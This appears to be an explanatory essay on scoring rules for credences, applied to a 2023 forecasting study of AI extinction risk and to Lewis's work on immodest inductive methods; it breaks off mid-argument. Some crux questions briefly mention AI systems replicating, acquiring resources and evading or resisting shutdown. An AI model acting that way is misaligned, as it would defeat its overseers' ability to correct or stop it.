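# Why each camp in the AI risk debate expects its own probabilities to be the most accurate

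## Credences, accuracy and the two camps

Much of the debate about AI risk comes down to the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe this century on the scale of human extinction. Two groups of informed people estimate this probability very differently. In a 2023 study, the typical answer was 20 percent in the concerned camp and 0.12 percent in the skeptical camp. Members of both camps have largely seen the same arguments, so neither can easily attribute the gap to the other's ignorance. Each camp also expects its own number to be the more accurate one. This follows from some fairly simple mathematics about how to measure accuracy, and it would hold even if both camps were perfectly reasonable.

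### Measuring the error of a credence

A credence is a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainty that something is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). A weather forecaster who gives rain tomorrow a 70 percent chance has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Her credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reduces to two conditions. The first is that a logical truth gets credence 1 and a contradiction gets 0. The second is that when two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So a coherent forecaster with 0.7 in rain has 0.3 in a dry day. Coherence is a weak demand, since someone who gives rain a 1 percent chance in the middle of a monsoon is still coherent as long as she gives a dry day 99 percent.

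Squared error, also called the Brier score, is the usual measure of how far a credence is from the truth. A credence q in rain has an error of (1−q)² if it rains and q² if it stays dry. A credence of 0.7 therefore has an error of 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

This measure already gives a reason to be coherent. Suppose the forecaster had credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in a dry day, which add up to more than 1. Her two errors would sum to 0.34 if it rained and 0.74 if it didn't. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, the sums would be 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower in both cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that beats it in every possible outcome, and no coherent set has such an alternative. The result therefore can't settle which of two coherent people is more accurate. A credence of 0.7 in rain has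 a smaller error than 0.2 if it rains and a larger one if it doesn't, so nobody can tell which is more accurate until the day is over.

Before the outcome is known, the forecaster can calculate a credence's expected inaccuracy, which is its average error over the possible outcomes, weighted by her own credences in those outcomes. For her own credence of 0.7 in rain, this is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For a credence of 0.9, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. She therefore expects 0.9 to be less accurate, even though she thinks rain is likely and 0.9 would be more accurate if it rained.

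The general result takes a few lines of algebra. Let p be the credence of the person doing the expecting and q the credence under assessment. The expected squared error of q is

p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²

= p − 2pq + pq² + q² − pq²

= p − 2pq + q²

= p(1−p) + (q−p)².

The last step adds and subtracts p². The term p(1−p) is the error she expects because she doesn't know whether it will rain. It doesn't contain q, so it is the same for every credence she might assess. The term (q−p)² is the extra error she expects from a credence that differs from hers. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so anyone with credence p expects p to have a smaller error than any other number.

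A second forecaster gives rain 20 percent. The first expects an error of 0.21 for herself and 0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46 for him. He expects 0.16 for himself and 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 for her. Each expects the other's error to be 0.25 higher than their own, because (q−p)² doesn't change when p and q swap places. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only because each forecaster weights the outcomes by their own probabilities.

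He expects less error for himself (0.16) than she does for herself (0.21) only because his credence is more extreme, so the difference is not evidence that he is more accurate. Expected error is p(1−p), which is largest when p is one half and shrinks to zero at either end, so even a person who is certain of something false expects no error.

The result holds only when the rival credence is a fixed number, as q is in the derivation. If a colleague has already looked out of the window on the day in question, his or her credence varies with the weather, so the result doesn't apply. The forecaster expects that credence to be more accurate than her own, whatever it turns out to be. She would like to hear it, but she can't adopt it yet because she doesn't know whether it is near 0 or near 1.

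### Why the choice of score matters

A score is strictly proper if every coherent person expects her own credences, and no others, to do best by it. Squared error is strictly proper, as the derivation shows for a single proposition. So is the log score, the negative of the natural logarithm of the credence that a person gave to what in fact happened. Absolute error, the plain distance between the credence and the truth, is not. It is 1−q if it rains and q if it doesn't, so the 70 percent forecaster expects a credence q to have an absolute error of

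0.7(1−q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q.

This falls linearly as q rises and is lowest at q = 1. So she expects certainty of rain to be more accurate than her own credence, although she isn't certain of rain. Her expectations under the three scores are as follows:

| Credence in rain | Squared error | Log score | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
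| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If accuracy were measured by absolute error, a member of the concerned camp with a credence of 0.2 in catastrophe would expect an error of 0.32 from that credence and only 0.2 from a credence of zero. She would therefore expect people who dismissed the risk altogether to be more accurate than she was. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, calls such credences self-undermining, because a person who held one would have to think "my credence is this, but a different one would be more accurate". Absolute error can even favour incoherent credences. In Levinstein's example, somebody draws one ball at random from an urn that holds a red, a green and a blue one. A person with credence 1/3 in each colour has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball comes out, while a person with credence 0 in all three has a total of 1.

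Still, absolute error is about the most natural measure of distance, so excluding it needs an argument. The philosopher James Joyce offered one in 2009, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Every coherent credence is the only rational response to some possible evidence. For example, a forecaster who learns only that the objective chance of rain is 0.7 should have a credence of 0.7. But if she expected another number to score at least as well, she could rationally move to it, and 0.7 would not be the only rational response. So every legitimate score must be strictly proper.

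The argument's weak point is the claim that every set of coherent credences could be uniquely rational. Alan Hájek objected that there may be no objective chances for propositions about the chances themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*. The entry itself suggests that the same worry might extend to ethical and mathematical propositions. Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, add that some coherent credences are plainly irrational, since a person could be sure that the chance of rain is 1 and also sure that it won't rain without breaking any law of probability. They treat a score as a record of how much a person values truth and dislikes error, and deny that only proper scores are admissible.

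Levinstein gives a more practical argument for proper scores. People use a credence in rain to decide whether to take an umbrella, whether to drive or walk, and which bets to accept. They rarely know in advance which decisions they will face, so they can evaluate a credence by averaging the losses it would lead to across all of them. The statistician Mark Schervish proved that, under some natural assumptions, this average is a proper score. This gives even someone who finds Joyce's argument shaky a decent reason to use proper scores. But theorists reject improper scores largely because they make some credences self-undermining, so we learn nothing new about either camp when its members expect to do best by a proper score.

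### Coherent, rational and right

Coherence isn't enough for rationality, as the monsoon case shows, and philosophers disagree about how much more rationality requires. Uniqueness is the view that any body of evidence allows exactly one rational set of credences about a given set of propositions. If uniqueness is correct and the two camps have the same evidence, at most one of them has a rational credence in catastrophe. Permissivists reject uniqueness and hold that at least one body of evidence allows several rational sets of credences. A permissivist can accept that both camps are rational on the same evidence, but doesn't have to, since the evidence about AI may allow only one rational set.

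### Three meanings of modesty

The words "modest" and "immodest" have three meanings in these discussions, and it is easy to slide between them.

One notion of immodesty concerns expected accuracy and goes back to a 1971 paper by the philosopher David Lewis. In Blackwell and Drucker's version, a person is modest if she expects some particular rival set of credences to be more accurate than her own, and immodest otherwise. If accuracy is measured with a strictly proper score, every coherent person is immodest and expects her own credences to be more accurate than any particular rival set.

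"Modesty" can also mean doubt about one's own rationality, which is the subject of Kevin Dorst's *Modest epistemology* (2020), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Suppose the forecaster has slept badly and isn't sure she has read the charts correctly. She thinks it equally likely that they support 0.6 and that they support 0.8, and she would adopt either figure if she knew the charts supported it. Her credence in rain is therefore the average, 0.7. She expects the credence that the charts support, whichever it is, to have an error of 0.20 (the average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.8 × 0.2), against 0.21 for her own. But she expects 0.6 and 0.8, taken as fixed numbers, to have an error of 0.22 each, so she is still immodest in the expected-accuracy sense even though she doubts her own rationality.

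Finally, modesty can mean the advice to defer to your peers. Gregory Lewis's 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty* defends a strong form of this advice, which says you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally capable person. In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are equally capable and have shared all their reasons about whether a tree is an oak, but Adam ends up at 0.8 and Beatrice at 0.4. An outsider who knew only these numbers, and that the two were equally reliable, would have no reason to favour either and would settle on 0.6. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so Lewis thinks they should also settle on 0.6. If Adam then adds extra weight for his own reasons, he counts them twice, because they already went into his 0.8.

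Lewis wanted people to keep thinking for themselves. He suggested keeping two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered", and usually reporting the first so that others can combine it with their own. He conceded that most philosophers who work on disagreement reject views as strong as his, so his advice seems to require him to give it up. He responded by exempting rules about modesty from modesty, which he admitted was inelegant. He also conceded that it can be hard to say who the experts are. In the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have dismissed the idea of a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, but the physicists of the Manhattan Project would not have.

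Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and a prominent member of the concerned camp, took the other side in *Against Modest Epistemology* (GreaterWrong, 2017), which criticizes a broader family of views than Lewis's. He argued that a good reasoner uses all of her evidence, including evidence about her own methods and training, whereas a modest reasoner treats herself as an average member of a very wide class, such as people who think their own reasoning is good. By that rule, he argued, a person who is awake should give about a one-third probability to being asleep, since many dreamers also believe they are awake. Yudkowsky did accept deferring to people who had earned it. A colleague once heard his reasons and still disagreed with him. He trusted his own judgment over hers, and she turned out to be right. After that he hesitated to disagree with her, especially when she knew his reasons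 and they hadn't persuaded her.

The dreaming example works against a rule that ignores all detail about the individual. Lewis's rule doesn't quite do that, since he gives more weight to people with better information or judgment. The two differ over how far a person can trust her own assessment that she is the better judge. That is hard to assess on AI risk, because the camps also disagree about which kinds of expertise matter.

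While Adam's credence is 0.8, he expects 0.8 to be more accurate than 0.6. If Beatrice's opinion persuades him to move to 0.6, he will then expect 0.6 to be more accurate. He is immodest both before and after, in the sense that he expects his own credence to be the most accurate, so the algebra doesn't settle whether he should move. From here on, "immodest" has only that sense.

So both camps can be coherent and immodest, and if permissivism is true of this case, both can be rational on the same evidence. Does either camp learn anything from this about which one is right?

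## The 2023 study of two camps: 20 percent against 0.12 percent

The figures of 20 percent and 0.12 percent come from a project run from 1 April to 31 May 2023 by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call it an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In this kind of project, people who disagree work together under moderators, try to describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on the evidence that should change their minds.

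The institute had already tried something similar on a larger scale, a 2022 tournament in which specialists spent four months arguing with superforecasters, generalists with unusually good forecasting records. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither materially moved the other. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the case for AI risk, and others that the specialists had spent too long among people who agreed with them. The 2023 project tested both suspicions with 22 people and much more contact between them.

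### Choosing the two camps

The institute chose people who disagreed. Its eleven skeptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, came from the 2022 tournament, where each had given AI less than a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and had explained the forecast well. For the other camp, the institute looked for eleven people it expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. It began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and ended up with AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

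Part of the gap between the camps comes from how the study recruited participants, and the study can't show whether opinion at large falls into two clusters or spreads out more evenly. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist gave extinction from AI a 3 percent chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. That is a ratio of about 8, compared with more than 160 in 2023, although the 2023 question covered slightly more than extinction.

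In the 2023 study, an "existential catastrophe" meant that humanity either went extinct or collapsed without recovering. Collapse meant that, starting before 2100 and for at least a million years, either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population stayed below one million. AI counted as the cause only if more than 80 percent of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe wouldn't have happened without advances in AI after 2022. This demanding definition leaves out a disaster that kills most people but from which humanity recovers, and a permanent loss of human control that most people survive in reasonable comfort.

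### Eight weeks of argument

Over eight weeks the median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with somebody from the other camp. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Their forecasts moved as follows:

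| | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Individual forecasts varied a lot around the medians. By the end of the study, the most worried skeptic (2 percent) and the least worried concerned participant (2.4 percent) nearly agreed, while two members of the concerned camp were more than 50 percentage points apart.

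Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five went up, four went down and one corrected a typing error. The apparent mild convergence, including the fall in the concerned median, is weak evidence that the skeptics persuaded anybody, given the reasons people gave. Three of the six who came down credited the public and political response to AI, which was growing because OpenAI had just released GPT-4. One of these three went from 60 percent to 30. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. A fifth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition, and the sixth gave no reason.

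Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate either. At the end of the project, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two camps' lists largely matched. Both camps' lists for the skeptics included the arguments that killing everyone is very hard, that many things would have to go wrong by 2100, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Their lists for the concerned camp included the arguments that progress is fast, that competition makes developers careless, and that nobody yet knows how to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Rosenberg and colleagues concede that understanding an argument may take more than being able to summarize it, and some participants still felt that the other camp had misunderstood them.

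A concerned participant with the pseudonym Teshi explained how the two camps could reach such different numbers. The skeptics tended to list things that would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while Teshi and others did the same with things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive. With made-up figures, five steps toward disaster with a one-in-four chance each, given the steps before, multiply to about 0.1 percent. Three conditions for survival at 93 percent each multiply to about 80 percent, which leaves 20 percent for catastrophe. Both calculations are arithmetically correct and each could be part of a coherent set of credences, but the camps disagree about which list describes the world better.

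### What each camp expects of the other's number

Suppose two people hold the closing medians as their credences, and each treats the other's number as fixed. The table gives the inaccuracy each person expects from each number. Log scores are in nats, which means they use the natural logarithm.

| Person expecting | Score | Own number | Other number | Own advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned (20%) | Squared error | 0.160 | 0.200 | 0.0395 |
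| Skeptic (0.12%) | Squared error | 0.0012 | 0.041 | 0.0395 |
| Concerned (20%) | Log score | 0.50 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| Skeptic (0.12%) | Log score | 0.009 | 0.225 | 0.22 |

Under squared error, each camp expects the same advantage over the other, equal to the square of the gap between their probabilities. At the opening medians of 25 and 0.10 percent, that advantage would have been 0.062. It fell by more than a third during the project, almost entirely because the concerned camp's median fell.

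The log score breaks the symmetry. If a catastrophe happens, the skeptic's inaccuracy is 6.73 nats and the concerned person's is 1.61, a difference of 5.12. If it doesn't happen, the skeptic does better by only 0.222. The concerned person therefore expects an advantage of

0.2 × 5.12 − 0.8 × 0.222 = 0.85.

The skeptic, who gives the first outcome almost no weight, expects an advantage of

0.9988 × 0.222 − 0.0012 × 5.12 = 0.22.

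The concerned camp has a larger advantage under the log score because that score heavily penalizes very small credences in things that happen. This isn't evidence in the camp's favor, since the calculation starts from its own 20 percent. One skeptic, with the pseudonym Claire, began the project at one in a billion. By squared error, somebody at 20 percent expects Claire's number to do almost exactly as badly as the median skeptic's (0.2000 against 0.1995), because no credence can have an error above 1. By log score, she expects a penalty of 4.1 nats for Claire's number and 1.35 for the median skeptic's. People who think the difference between one in a thousand and one in a billion matters a great deal have a reason to prefer the log score.

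### Being more accurate in expectation and being closer

The concerned camp expects to be more accurate, even though it thinks the skeptics' number will probably turn out closer to the truth. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent believes there is an 80 percent chance that none will happen, in which case 0.12 percent will have been closer than 20 percent.

She still expects to be more accurate because her possible gain is much larger than her possible loss. If there is no catastrophe, her squared error is 0.04 and the skeptic's is practically zero, so she does worse by 0.04. If there is one, her error is 0.64 and the skeptic's is 0.998, so she does better by 0.358, nearly nine times as much. Weighted by her own credences, the gain is worth about 0.072 and the loss 0.032, which leaves the net gain of 0.0395 in the table. The skeptic expects a 99.88 percent chance of doing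 slightly better and a 0.12 percent chance of doing much worse.

Being closer to the outcome than a rival is also a poor goal. A concerned person who wanted only to beat the skeptics would state a credence of zero. She would then win if no catastrophe occurred, and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance of that. Like absolute error, this scoring method would reward her for stating a credence she doesn't hold.

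Reaching 2100 without a catastrophe would do little to vindicate the skeptics. Suppose an observer thinks the true chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 20 percent or 0.12 percent. The probability of survival to 2100 is 0.8 under the first figure and 0.9988 under the second, so survival favors the second by a factor of only 1.25. It should raise the observer's confidence in the skeptics' figure from 50 percent to about 56 percent. A catastrophe would favor the concerned camp's figure by a factor of 167, though it might leave no survivors to update their views.

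### How an outsider would rank the two numbers

An outsider with a credence of her own can work out which camp's number she expects to be more accurate. By squared error she simply prefers whichever number is nearer to hers. The tipping point is halfway between 0.12 and 20 percent, at about 10.1 percent. Under the log score, an outsider with credence r expects the two numbers to do equally well when

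5.12r = 0.222(1 − r),

which gives a tipping point of about 4.2 percent.

Outsiders above 10.1 percent therefore favor the concerned figure on both scores, and outsiders below 4.2 percent favor the skeptical figure on both. Between the two thresholds, the figure they favor depends on the score. An outsider at 7 percent expects a squared error of 0.082 from the concerned figure and 0.070 from the skeptical one, so by that score she thinks the skeptics are more accurate. By log score she expects 0.32 from the concerned figure and 0.47 from the skeptical one, so she thinks the concerned camp is more accurate. Both scores are strictly proper, which guarantees that she expects her own 7 percent to score best but doesn't determine how she should rank two other people's credences.

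An outsider with no view of her own might treat the camps as equally reliable and combine their figures, as the outsider in Gregory Lewis's oak tree example did. A simple average gives her 10.06 percent, which leads her to expect the camps to tie on squared error and the concerned camp to do better on log score. She could instead convert each figure to odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), multiply the two, and take the square root. Rosenberg and colleagues used this method to combine two people's forecasts on shorter-range questions. Converted back to a probability, the result is about 1.7 percent, which leads her to expect the skeptics to do better on both scores. So an outsider who starts out neutral can end up favoring either camp, depending on how she averages the forecasts and scores them.

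### The evidence that would move each camp

Much of the project was a search for cruxes, which here meant questions whose answers, usually known by 2030, would change participants' views about catastrophe by 2100. The participants and organizers came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into forecasting questions that took participants about ten minutes each, and four into questions that took about an hour each. Participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes and the probability of catastrophe if it was.

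The institute then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no. This number follows from the others, because a person's current probability, if coherent, equals the average of her probabilities given each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. For example, a concerned participant with the pseudonym Riley put the overall probability of catastrophe at 30 percent. Riley gave a 20 percent chance to a piece of good news that would lower it to 15 percent. Without the good news, Riley's probability had to be about 33.8 percent, since 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 33.75 = 30.

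The same rule limits the chance a skeptic can give to a large rise in her own estimate. If her estimate is 0.1 percent, she can give at most a 10 percent chance to its later being 1 percent or higher, because 10 percent of 1 percent is already 0.1 percent. A coherent skeptic therefore can't think it likely that future evidence will persuade her. This holds whether or not she is right about AI, so her low expectation of changing her mind isn't by itself a sign of stubbornness.

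The table gives median answers to some of the questions. Each median may come from a different person, so the numbers in a row don't have to average out as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: catastrophe if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: catastrophe if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
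| AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% | 17% / 23.4% | 0.25% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| At least two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of catastrophe | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
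| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The question in the first row had the most potential to bring the camps together. It was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to replicate on their own, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, this question, in its quick or longer form, had the largest expected reduction in disagreement. The runner-up came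 first for only seven pairs.

Even so, the reduction is small. A positive finding would raise the median skeptic's probability tenfold, but only to 1 percent, and leave the concerned median at 25 percent. Each side would then expect its own number to beat the other's by 0.058 in squared error, down from 0.062 at the start. A negative finding would do slightly more, lowering the concerned median to 22.8 percent and the expected advantage to 0.051. Both camps also thought a negative finding was more likely. So most of the agreement they could expect from this question would come from the concerned camp lowering its estimate slightly after a negative finding.

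One pair of participants shows how this works for individuals. Blake, a skeptic, started at 0.2 percent, and Yael, from the concerned camp, started at 22.9 percent. If the finding were positive, Blake would hardly move and Yael would go up to 30.5 percent, widening the gap from 22.7 to 30.3 percentage points. If it were negative, Yael would fall to 19.4 percent and the gap would shrink to 19.2 points. Their combined probability for a positive finding was 22 percent, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement by how much each person's log score would improve if they switched to the other's view and the other were right. By that measure, answering the question would remove about 5 percent of their disagreement.

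The concerned participants disagreed about whether a positive finding should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Some thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. Others thought it would be mildly reassuring, since competent testers would have caught the problem in time, and a few thought the two effects might cancel out. Similarly, across both camps, ten participants thought a year of world economic growth above 15 percent before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that very powerful AI had arrived. So settling a factual dispute about AI's progress wouldn't necessarily settle the dispute about risk.

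These conditional forecasts may be unreliable. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question in the second row, their median forecast of catastrophe if the deaths occurred rose to 37 percent. When they spent an hour, it fell to 17 percent, and individual answers ranged from 6 to 90 percent. The institute dropped 13 answers, about 2 percent of the total, because they were incoherent. People also don't seem to be very good at predicting their own changes of mind on this subject. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, but several of them then lowered their forecasts during the project because of policymakers' attention to AI.

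### Whose change of mind would count

For each camp, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6 percent, while seven of the nine skeptics who answered this question wouldn't change theirs at all. The skeptics gave much more weight to superforecasters. If the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament reached 5 percent, the median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1 percent, and otherwise would lower it to 0.02 percent. The concerned participants gave some weight to the superforecasters, but less than to the alignment researchers.

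This willingness to follow colleagues doesn't conflict with immodesty, because a colleague's estimate in 2030 will depend on what happens in the meantime, like that of the weather forecaster's colleague at the window. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants reasoned this way, treating a future change of mind as a sign that surprising evidence had turned up. The camps disagree about whose changes of mind would be such a sign. Gus, a skeptic, said that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently, and that any change in Gus's own estimate would depend on why they had changed their minds.

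This makes the dispute harder to resolve, because news from one camp's trusted experts can widen the gap. If the alignment researchers don't halve their estimates, the concerned median rises to 32 percent and the skeptical median doesn't change. This question was the most divisive by the institute's measure, and its answer would increase the median pair's disagreement by about 10 percent in expectation.

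No question came close to settling the matter for either camp. Rosenberg and colleagues compared each participant's best question with an imaginary oracle that would reveal whether AI caused a catastrophe. For the median concerned participant, the best question was worth about 5 percent as much as the oracle, and for the median skeptic about 10 percent. Better questions may exist that nobody thought of. 2030 is also a long way from 2100, and people can interpret the same result differently. A concerned person told that an AI system had resisted shutdown may imagine a system that defies governments, while a skeptic may imagine a minor incident that only technically fits the description.

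### Disagreement beyond 2100

Despite their different headline figures, the camps agreed on some related questions. Both strongly expected AI to outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 percent among the skeptics and 88 percent in the concerned camp. They also gave similar answers about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, which included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in human well-being. The median was 40 percent in the concerned camp and 30 percent among the skeptics. On that question, each camp would expect its squared error to be only 0.01 lower than the other's.

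The camps differed mainly on timing. The concerned participants gave a 35 percent chance of one of these outcomes happening before 2100, and the skeptics gave 7.6 percent. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median skeptic said 2450. Several skeptics thought that even very capable AI would leave a long tail of important tasks to humans, or that robots would lag well behind software. The skeptics also gave a 20 percent chance that the world would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 percent in the concerned camp.

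The camps stayed far apart when they forecast a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Their medians were 32 and 1 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues describe these forecasts as closer than those for existential catastrophe because the ratio between them is much smaller. But the gap in percentage points is wider, and the squared-error advantage that each side would expect is 0.096, more than twice the 0.0395 at the closing medians for existential catastrophe. So the camps also disagree about whether AI would kill most of humanity, not just about whether a few people would survive.

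Some of the disagreement seems to go beyond AI. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants gave such reasoning more weight, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both camps accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned camp thought it was the claim that humans would go on surviving alongside something smarter than themselves.

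Neither camp could point to a record of success on questions like these. Most evidence about forecasting skill concerns geopolitical events up to two years ahead. Many participants described their forecasts as speculative. Rosenberg and colleagues think the camps began with different prior probabilities and that eight weeks of discussion gave them little new evidence about what AI would do.

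## Lewis's consumer magazines: why rating oneself highly earns no trust

Members of either camp have no track record to consult, so they have to judge their own accuracy with the same reasoning that produced their forecasts. David Lewis (not the Gregory Lewis of the oak tree example) described this circularity in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971). He imagines somebody choosing an inductive method, which is a rule for how strongly to believe any hypothesis given any body of evidence. She would like the most accurate method, but she could identify it only if she already knew the facts she wants to estimate, so the best she can do is choose the method with the highest estimated accuracy.

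Estimating which method is most accurate also requires a method, and different methods can rank different ones first. Lewis compared the problem to consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader who used those rankings to decide which magazine to trust would already have to trust one of them.

In 1971, Lewis defined a method as immodest if a person using it to estimate its own accuracy and that of its rivals would rate it at least as accurate as every rival. Whether a method is immodest can depend on which rivals are included, how accuracy is measured and what the evidence is.

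Lewis thought that passing this test earned a method little trust, because "immodesty is too easy to come by." He borrowed an example from the philosopher Stephen Barker, in which somebody asks a fortune teller whether crystal gazing is reliable. She replies that she has investigated empirically, by looking into her crystal ball, and found that it is.

Failing the test matters more than passing it, because a method that rates a rival above itself can't be trusted completely. Suppose a reader trusts Consumer Bulletin completely, and it rates Consumer Reports a best buy and itself unacceptable. If she follows the advice, she will stop trusting Consumer Bulletin, and if she ignores it, she never trusted the magazine completely. Likewise, somebody whose method favors a rival should switch to the rival, and keep switching until she reaches a method that favors itself. So Lewis regarded immodesty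 as necessary for trust but not sufficient, and thought that immodest methods had to "compete among themselves on other grounds". Both AI camps pass the test if they measure accuracy by squared error, so they would have to compete on the evidence about AI.

### One survivor among Carnap's methods

How much the test achieves depends on how many methods fail it. Lewis tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described in 1952. They apply to a population whose members fall into k kinds, such as an urn of red and black balls (k = 2). If somebody has drawn s balls, sᵢ of them of kind i, her credence that the next ball is of that kind is

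(sᵢ + λ/k) / (s + λ).

The number λ (lambda) measures caution. It works like adding λ imaginary balls to the sample, split equally between the two colors. After drawing six red balls and two black ones, a person with λ = 2 adds one imaginary ball of each color and has a credence of 7/10 in red. With λ = 0 she adds nothing and uses the observed share, 3/4. With a very large λ her credence stays near one half whatever she draws.

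Carnap measured a method's inaccuracy by considering all the samples of some fixed size that a person could draw from the population, using the method to estimate each kind's share from each sample, and averaging the squared errors. By this measure, the best λ depends on how mixed the population is. If all the balls are the same color, λ = 0 is best, because the first ball reveals everything. If the colors are evenly split, the larger λ is, the better. Lewis showed that a person should favor

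λ′ = (1 − R) / (R − 1/k),

where R is her estimate of the sum of the squared shares. This is also the chance that two random draws match if she puts the first ball back before the second draw.

After drawing six red balls and two black ones from a very large urn, a person with λ = 2 estimates R at about 0.62. She therefore expects a more cautious method, with a λ of about 3.2, to be more accurate than her own. If she adopts λ = 3.2, her estimate of R changes and she then favors a λ of about 4. She can stop only at λ = 6, where she expects her own method to be the most accurate and has a credence of 0.64 that the next ball will be red. Lewis proved that, whatever the sample, exactly one of Carnap's methods is immodest in this way.

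This would single out one acceptable λ for each sample, which seemed to solve the problem of choosing a method. But if the sample is empty or all of one kind, that λ is 0. Somebody who has drawn a single red ball would then have to be certain that the next one is red. With no evidence, she would have to be certain that any two balls match. Lewis thought this was plainly unreasonable.

Sensible methods fail the test by very little. For an urn of 100 balls, Lewis's equations imply that a person with λ = 2 who has drawn one red ball should prefer λ = 1.94, which would raise her credence in red from 0.667 to 0.670. That small difference makes her fail, even though a person who jumps to certainty passes. This makes it hard to accept Lewis's claim that any immodest method deserves more trust than any method that isn't, at least when Carnap's measure is used to determine which methods are immodest.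 Lewis preferred to blame the measure and keep the requirement.

### Spielman's objection

In *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, Spielman (1972) argued that Lewis had made a conceptual error in setting up his equations. He claimed that correcting it makes all of Carnap's admissible methods immodest and the test worthless. In his reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis describes the correction as a remedy, which is that people should disregard circumstances their evidence has ruled out when they estimate accuracy.

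In the urn example, a person has drawn six red balls and two black ones. Carnap's measure includes samples other than the one she drew. She has some evidence that the urn is fairly mixed, so she expects a more cautious method to do better for someone starting with a fresh sample. But she wants to know what to believe given the eight balls she has drawn.

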